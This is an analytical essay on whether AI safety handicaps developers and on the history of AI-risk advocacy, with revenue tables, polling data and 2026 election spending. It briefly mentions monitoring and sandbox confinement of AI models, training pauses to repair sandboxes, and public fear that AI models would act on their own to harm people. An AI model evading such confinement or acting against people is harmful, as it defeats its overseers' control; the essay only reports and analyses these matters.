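Revenue figures show no sign that customers have begun to leave OpenAI, which suggests that restraint is not yet a heavy handicap. Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Annualized revenue is a short period's sales, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Stock-market filing |
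| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Stock-market filing |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Amended filing |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Amended filing |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion, annualized | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion, annualized | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion, annualized | Unnamed sources |
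| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Nearly $50 billion, annualized | Press report on investor documents |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed source |

Anthropic's annual figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and its quarterly figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the 2024 and 2025 figures, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The August figure comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).

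Such numbers need careful reading. Journalists first put OpenAI's revenue figure for the end of September at about $70 billion. The Financial Times then found a figure close to $50 billion in documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

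OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter when it paused training twice, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while Anthropic's grew by about 47%, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to models people disliked, data retention problems, a possible seasonal dip and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right about Astra, OpenAI won customers with a model whose release it had slowed for safety reasons.

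This is still weak evidence that pausing does little commercial harm. Customers in September were using models trained months earlier, so any damage from a pause would show up later, when a rival released something better. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without the pauses. It also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to an unnamed source in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A company that depends on investors to cover such losses may not be able to afford a long delay.

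Monitoring could also become a serious expense. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If monitoring had added 20% to all of that spending, it would have cost about $1.8 billion, more than the company's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the same period. The real cost would be lower, because OpenAI's estimate covers only some uses of compute. But a rival that skipped monitoring could spend that money on research.

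Developers' spending on safety is weak evidence of what adequate safety would cost. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research compute into safety during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In its filing, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear.

### Nielsen's objection to cheap alignment

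In 2025 the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people who work on alignment because they fear advanced AI may be making it arrive sooner. If alignment makes AI products better, it attracts customers and investors, who pay for more capable models.

Anthropic sells a carefully trained assistant, and by 30 September 2026 it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that using AI to speed up its own research might make capabilities advance faster than its safety measures. These facts don't show how much of Anthropic's growth came from alignment work, since better algorithms and more compute also improved the product.

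One reply is that developers without a low-tax alignment method will usually not align their systems at all. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, and so would have a reason to leave future systems unaligned. This is a good reason to want low-tax methods once a dangerous system is possible, but a weaker reason to improve today's products unless the same methods will still work on much more capable systems.

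Developers might also soon have made language models useful without RLHF. The InstructGPT experiment gives this some support. A well-written prompt improved GPT-3's answers, and training the model to imitate contractors' answers improved them further, before any RLHF. RLHF then added another clear improvement, so it probably made models useful sooner, but by less than a comparison with the raw model suggests.

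The objection looks weakest against monitoring and confinement, which customers don't pay for, but even these can speed up development when they allow a company to proceed. Anthropic's original policy made safeguards a condition of launching more capable models, and OpenAI restarted its training once it had repaired its sandboxes. Safeguards that work are meant to allow this, but Nielsen's worry applies to safeguards that merely look convincing, and more strongly than it does to a polite chatbot.

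### A verdict on each cost

Training large models to follow instructions improved them, and a developer that skipped this training would have had a worse product. The assumption that safety is a handicap is therefore false for helpfulness, but early writers had little reason to claim that making models helpful would put a developer at a disadvantage.

Training models to refuse harmful requests does reduce their capabilities, though by less than the worst experiments suggest. Poorly chosen safety data can ruin a model's reasoning, but researchers have found ways to avoid much of the damage. Most public measurements come from open models much weaker than the ones companies sell, so the size of the loss in the best models is uncertain. Nothing published so far suggests the loss is large enough to decide which company leads.

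The assumption has held up best for restraint. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped some of its training for a few weeks and kept growing, which is more than many pessimists would have predicted. No developer has stopped long enough for a rival to overtake it, so nobody has measured the loss that early writers feared. Anthropic expected that loss to be large enough to justify withdrawing its pledge, and according to thezvi, it made clear in its filing that it would not slow down on its own.

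The handicap comes from stopping while others continue. A rule that made every leading developer stop at the same time would remove most of that handicap, but governments would have to impose it, and many early writers doubted that the public would ever ask them to.

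## Expected public indifference and the case for quiet work, 2000–2022

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up research on technologies that could copy themselves. He said he first became alarmed in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

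Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishing them. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar argument about AI. They thought that smarter-than-human AI might eradicate diseases, and that the prospect of such benefits, along with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky's group both assumed that people would want the technology too much to give it up, rather than that the public would be indifferent.

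### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people had to cooperate for each to work.

| Strategy | Who has to act | Yudkowsky's judgement | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because a few defectors can ruin it | Unworkable | Giving up AI |
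| Majoritarian | Most legislators, voters or countries | Sometimes workable, over decades | Slowing AI down |
| Local | A few people with enough will, talent and money | Ordinarily the "most plausible" | Building the first friendly AI |

Joy's proposal works only if every group complies. Suppose 200 groups could build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping a promise not to. A majority would almost certainly keep it, but the chance that all 200 would is only about 13%.

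Yudkowsky preferred local strategies because they were easier to carry out. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving global political change. A political movement takes decades and needs luck, including a public already willing to listen. He also warned that history books mostly describe the movements that had an impact. He therefore treated the public's attitude as one uncertain part of the difficulty. He even thought that if someone had first proposed AI in 2007, people would have demanded to know how the researchers were managing the risks.

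Yudkowsky's preference also depended on his view that a sudden jump in capability was likely. If the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones, researchers could copy one another's successes. Laws could make them report their safety methods or penalise them for damage. But if the first AI to pass some threshold could wipe out humanity, even a large majority of careful researchers would not be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that if no jump came, people should be able to switch to a majoritarian strategy, which needs most researchers to cooperate but not all. By his argument, evidence of gradual progress was a reason to try political measures.

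### Four reasons for keeping quiet

People who preferred quiet work had several reasons, which they often mixed together. The simplest was that the public would not care. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reported hearing that AI professors were practically impossible to convince of the risk, let alone a large part of humanity. She also quoted Steven Byrnes, whose reason was slightly different. He expected people to care about AI but to want more of it, and he thought regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

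Another reason for working quietly was that attention would draw more people into building AGI. This was plausible because Yudkowsky's talks and contacts had helped DeepMind's founders. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) gave a narrower version of this argument, about research results rather than public warnings. MIRI feared that an insight into alignment might also help people build more capable systems.

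Talk of doom could also damage the field's academic standing. MIRI argued that someone who campaigned about AI risk in 1998 would have had little success with serious thinkers, because the arguments were still confused and good scientists could tell. On this view, concern spread among AI researchers only after its main proponents had clearer ideas, which *Superintelligence* later presented. But AI was also improving quickly in those years, so it is hard to know how much the clearer arguments contributed. Byrnes worried instead that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites" if the advocates pushed for regulation. Better arguments might not prevent that, because people can resent a restriction even when they understand the reasons for it.

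Finally, publicity might split the issue along party lines. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to advance, so a party can rarely pass a law alone, and a cause tied to one party may do worse than one that neither has noticed. People wrote about this worry less than the others. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not mention it in 2010, and it does not appear in MIRI's 2018 reasons for secrecy or in the long list of objections that Grace collected.

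If the public is indifferent, a campaign achieves nothing, whereas the other three reasons for keeping quiet imply that it does harm. Someone could hold all four reasons by applying them to different audiences, for example by expecting voters to be indifferent and investors to get excited. But evidence that voters care would then remove only one of the four.

### Small meetings and closed research

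Quiet work meant talking to people who were already interested or who had influence over AI. In 2010 the institute was running annual conferences called Singularity Summits, hosting visiting fellows and building academic contacts. It did not rule out reaching more people. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of strategy posts, listed raising awareness of safety concerns as one option, alongside forming a team to build friendly AI.

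The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the results in a 2017 talk. Before a meeting in Puerto Rico about two years earlier, only a handful of people had thought seriously and full-time about AI safety. By 2017 the leading AI groups had safety teams, and many of their senior people had attended a second meeting at Asilomar in California. This is good evidence that private persuasion could get AI developers to study safety, but it did not get them to build AI more slowly. Dafoe called stopping AI progress "politically infeasible".

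In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI feared that its work might help AI developers, and it explained why by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, which makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own work would resemble.

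MIRI also wanted its researchers to think freely. Some had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported that their discussions ranged further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared. MIRI doubted that outsiders would miss much, saying that most physicists could have ignored Michael Faraday's notebooks and waited for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

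None of these reasons concerns public indifference. MIRI thought well-aimed outreach could be very valuable, but that most research motivated by AGI safety already served that purpose, so MIRI could do more good by working on the problem itself. It expected secrecy to make recruitment, fundraising and collaboration harder. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that recruitment was going well, but it came out too soon to show much about the policy's effects. The policy's most serious drawback was probably the loss of outside criticism.

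### What people knew about opinion

The evidence about opinion came mainly from experts. Dafoe described a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He remarked that people in an industry do not often say this about their own activities. The survey is evidence against the idea that professors were impossible to convince, though researchers can give that answer without changing what they do.

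Other evidence was anecdotal. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the talk, recalled that seven to ten years earlier "only weirdos" had seemed willing to discuss the subject. Dafoe had since presented it at political science workshops, where none of the doctoral students thought it was crazy. When Wired asked President Obama about superintelligence, he hesitated, then said that his advisers did not consider it a pressing concern. When Dafoe discussed AI with family and friends, someone asked why people didn't just avoid building it if it was so risky.

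Wired had also given the danger some coverage by publishing Joy's essay in 2000. But a magazine essay is weak evidence of what its readers believe, and weaker evidence of what they would vote for. Dafoe's group was still surveying the public in 2017, nine years after Yudkowsky's chapter. Both the people who expected indifference and those who expected concern were therefore relying largely on their own impressions.

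### Grace's case for slowing down

In 2004, Wei Dai urged the institute to publicise the danger. In 2022, Grace found that people around her who feared extinction from AI had still hardly considered slowing it down. She meant anything from cutting funds for AI research to halting certain kinds of work until someone could show that they were safe. She mockingly wrote that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, given up because it was too hard, and then said that asking others to stop would be delusional.

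She objected most strongly to this double standard. It is a good objection to Yudkowsky's cost comparison, which counted only what each strategy would cost to attempt, not its chance of success. He acknowledged in the same chapter that getting the first AI right was an extremely difficult technical challenge. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100 million project has a 1% chance of making AI safe, and a $1 billion campaign has a 20% chance of slowing AI enough to make it safe. The campaign then offers twice the chance of success per dollar.

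Grace also argued that restraint is common. The United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have held back human cloning without an explicit agreement. Her cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they are weaker evidence about races, because a country that forbids cloning does not expect to be conquered by one that allows it. Some people also told her that fast progress is safer because it is smoother. For example, if chips kept improving while developers held back, AI might advance in a larger jump when they resumed.

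She argued that coordination need not involve a world government. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it is bad for them, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes because it would look odd. Researchers might avoid dangerous work for similar reasons. However, one person who breaks a dress custom does not spoil it for everyone else, whereas a single team that ignored a research norm might build the AI that all the others had refused to build. Yudkowsky saw this weakness in unanimous strategies. It matters less when only a few firms can afford the hardware.

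She answered the fear of losing a race with a simple game. Two players each own 10 units of wealth and can build AI at a cost of 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one has built it, that player takes the other's 10 units. The table shows a player's average gain or loss.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
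| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if they trust each other enough. Holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 80% likely to do the same.

The result also depends on the chance of disaster. If it is below 45%, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%. But her game treats extinction as no worse than being robbed by a rival, and she admitted that she had made up its numbers. Even with a 10% chance of disaster, each player does best by copying the other if extinction is more than eight times as bad as being robbed, and most people would surely consider it far worse.

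In a more detailed model, Grace supposed that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. With the values she chose, the careful side did best by putting everything into safety, even though its rival put everything into speed. Her friends doubted that a rival would use the research, and if it didn't, this advantage would disappear. But the 2013 race model left out shared research, which makes racing look more necessary than it may be. Grace added that if fear of China was the only thing stopping the United States from regulating AI, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

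Some people considered it a betrayal to campaign against AI researchers who were friends of the safety community. Grace replied that most researchers do not want to destroy the world and that nobody has a moral right to endanger it. She is right that this makes "betrayal" the wrong word. She accepted that companies might still punish critics by shutting them out, so advocates who relied on private influence had something to lose. People outside the safety community had no such ties and could campaign at much less risk.

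Her evidence that the public would listen was the weakest part of the essay. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including a make-up artist who ranted to her about it at length and a driver in Santiago who excitedly agreed. People are often polite to passengers and customers, and agreeing in conversation is much easier than changing one's vote. But she was answering the claim that ordinary people were practically impossible to convince, and even a few such conversations cast doubt on it. Many of the conversations took place before the pandemic, so some people were willing to worry about AI years before ChatGPT was released and before they had used anything like it.

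## Public concern and political action, 2022–2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who had never read about AI risk could judge the technology for themselves. Within months, warnings that had circulated among specialists for two decades reached national newspapers, parliaments and the White House press room.

### Two statements and a summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading developer paused. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

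In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the second statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. Signing was easy because the sentence didn't commit them to anything, but afterward nobody could fairly call extinction risk a worry that only outsiders had.

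In November 2023, Britain held the first government summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree on any limits.

### MIRI turns to the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over alignment research. Its researchers had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-4 had made some of them think that dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. MIRI also made this change because the public and policymakers had been more willing to listen than it expected.

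Stewart, who had just joined MIRI's communications team, listed some of the evidence in its newsletter. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum by asking his guests, who included MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

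MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood it far better. If that proved impossible, it hoped they would at least build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later, which it called an "off switch". MIRI thought that even this work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

One MIRI staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. The staff member thought that regulators and company executives lacked solid technical arguments, which MIRI could supply. This was a reasonable view of what MIRI did best, but people had been trying to persuade company executives in private since before 2017, and this had not slowed anyone down.

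### How many people worry, and about what

In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's earlier surveys, the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52% the following August. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, while concern among adults under 30 kept rising and reached 55% in June 2026.

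People have become more worried while using AI more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. But regular users are less worried than others. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 71% of people who used generative AI daily called AI just another technology that humans would learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because worried people avoid it.

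Most of this concern is about dangers other than human extinction, the one early writers had in mind. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger on the list. Still, a third of the public is a large share for an idea that people in 2010 could hardly discuss without embarrassment.

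Many people also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. People who expect AI to harm mainly others may sincerely want the government to act but still vote based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

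### What the wording does

Pollsters can get an even split or a large majority depending on the choices they offer. In 2025, Gallup asked whether AI was an ordinary technology or a threat. A December 2025 Fox News poll asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of other countries. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development and included a middle option, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The ABC poll asked about AI's effects on society and then on respondents themselves.

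| Poll | People asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Latest in a long line of useful technologies, or a new kind that threatens people | 49% each |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52%, 9%, 37% |
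| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Good or bad for society | 42% good, 57% bad |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Good or bad for you personally | 50% good, 49% bad |

Some of the differences may be due to the dates and samples, but the same people answered both ABC questions. Replacing "society" with "you" changed the result from a clear majority against AI to an even split.

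The Fox question forces a choice that many people would rather avoid. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Politicians on either side can therefore quote a majority, and a poll that mentions only the danger or only China will overstate support for the sponsor's position.

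Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. It found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. AP-NORC was not advocating for caution and offered a middle option, yet it got a similar result three years later, so the 2023 result was probably not due to who paid for the survey.

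People agree much less about who should slow AI down. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. An elected official who wants to act on the public's concern therefore can't claim a clear mandate.

### Worry and votes

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), no more than 1% named advances in computers or technology in any month from April to September 2026. Gallup doesn't count AI separately, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might simply answer "jobs". Even so, hardly anyone named AI itself. In Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), published days before the November elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

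In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres.

The November exit polls seem to contradict this. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters told NBC that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue.

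The questions measure different things. A voter can call ten issues major factors because the question doesn't make her choose between them, but she can name only one or two problems when Gallup asks her to think of them herself. The exit polls also asked about data centres, which people dislike for many reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes a survey its writers ran in August, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views. Concern about the environment came up in 28% of the answers, and broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%.

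Public concern about AI matters more to politicians when it changes how people vote. Suppose a member of Congress represents 300,000 voters, and 64% of them think AI is developing too fast. If 1% of those people would change their vote over it, the member would lose 1,920 votes by ignoring them, which matters only in a very close race. If 10% would, the loss would be 19,200 votes, or 6.4% of the total, which few members could risk.

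### Appeals, state laws and a voluntary accord

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. They included Steve Bannon, who had been Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser. Nobody in the early debate had proposed giving the public a veto, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had thought the brightest researchers should decide.

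Employees of AI companies also voiced concern in an open letter in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two require rivals or governments to agree.

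State legislatures did more than Congress. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in 2025. The 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, and Illinois has also passed a law. None of these laws requires developers to slow down. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The margin suggests that senators expected voters to care about the issue.

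In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

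In the AP-NORC poll shortly afterwards, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

### Industry money and the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

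| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before all the races had been called. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of which cause was more popular, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were in safe seats or had hardly any record on AI. Some candidates also disappointed the group. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favour of state regulation that its funders opposed.

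The most famous contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. A primary involves too many other issues to be a referendum on AI, but the result shows that supporters of regulation can lose even when they spend nearly twice as much as their opponents.

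The victory also lost the winners some donor support. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Another large donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group in October. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt.

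Democrats did very well in November 2026, and many had campaigned against data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Hinojosa defeated the incumbent, Greg Abbott, even though he had promised earlier in the year to stop issuing permits for new data centres. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio, though trackers differ on the exact count.

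These results are hard to attribute to data centres alone, because voters had many reasons to punish the president's party, including high prices and a war. A Wisconsin poll found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after allowing for party and ideology. This suggests that the issue helped Democrats, but people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them.

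The local measures are better evidence because voters decided a single question in each and almost always answered the same way. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had found in May that seven in ten American adults opposed having an AI data centre nearby, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. A town can refuse a data centre, but nobody can vote against a training run, and most people would not know when one was happening.

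### The four reasons against the record

Public indifference was one of four reasons that early advocates of quiet work gave for it. Polls show that the public has not been indifferent since 2023. They also count against Byrnes's version of this reason, which was that people would care about AI but want more of it. He was partly right, since people use AI more each year and want to stay ahead of China, but most still say it is developing too fast.

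The fear that attention would bring more people into the AI race was justified at first, since Yudkowsky's early talks and introductions helped DeepMind get started. By 2023 it was a weaker reason to avoid publicity about the danger. ChatGPT had already shown investors what the technology could do, and another warning from MIRI can hardly have added much to its appeal.

Campaigning does not seem to have ruined the field's reputation among scientists. Hundreds of them signed the extinction statement two months after Yudkowsky's extremely alarming article in TIME. The same article might still have done harm in 2005, before scientists had seen AI improve so much and before some of them had heard better versions of the arguments.

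Party division was the least discussed reason and now looks like the most serious. In the 2023 YouGov survey, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differ, so the gap may not have grown as much as these figures suggest. But about three-quarters of Democrats now think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and in November Democrats campaigned on the issue while the Republican president mocked it.

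People who warned about extinction probably did not cause most of this division. Trump's support for the industry and the Democrats' campaign against data centres are more obvious causes, and both would have existed without MIRI's warnings. Many Republicans also remain sympathetic. In the August survey, 52% of them opposed data centres in their own communities, and Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican candidate backed by Public First, has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

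### Did quiet work lose time?

Wei Dai called for more publicity in 2004 and Grace for more effort to slow AI in 2022, so critics can fairly say that MIRI took until 2024 to do what others had long recommended. The usual reply is that nobody would have listened before capable products existed. Pew's figures support this reply, because concern barely changed in the year before ChatGPT's release and then rose by 14 points in the eight months after it. No campaign a small charity could afford would have had that effect.

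But the same surveys show that 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited in 2021. They were a potential audience for advocates, even if most were thinking about jobs and privacy. Anyone who expected powerful AI should also have expected it to attract public attention, and could have drafted laws and got to know legislators before it did. Stewart's newsletter shows that MIRI had done little of this. In 2024, MIRI's team for the technical side of AI regulation had two members, and MIRI hoped to expand it to between five and eight by the end of the year.

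How much time advocates lost by staying quiet depends on when they should have started speaking out. In 2008 they would have had little to ask for, because no government could have policed the small, hidden teams that Yudkowsky expected. By about 2020 progress plainly depended on large training runs, which governments could see and limit. MIRI had made its research secret by default in 2018 and did not put policy first until 2024. Preparation would have been most useful in those years, and the small-team assumption was a large part of why it had seemed pointless.

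### Indifference, low priority and inability to act

Early writers on AI risk assumed that the public would be indifferent to it, which was wrong at least after 2022. Nobody had properly measured public concern before then, so the assumption was a guess. Treating it as fact was harmful because it discouraged people from checking it.

AI is still a low priority for most voters. They want it slowed down, but few name it as the country's biggest problem, and they have reacted most strongly to buildings, bills and jobs. This could change quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in July did not make AI a leading issue, but an accident that killed people might, and so might a wave of redundancies among people who now expect only others to lose their jobs.

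Federal AI legislation would face procedural obstacles even if voters cared more about the issue. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". It also needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A determined minority can therefore block a federal law that most people want, and a group that wants no law only needs to keep enough members of one party on its side. States can act more easily, and some have, but a state law can't bind a developer in China. The people who expected politics to fail may still be right about the federal government, but because of these obstacles rather than the reason they usually gave.
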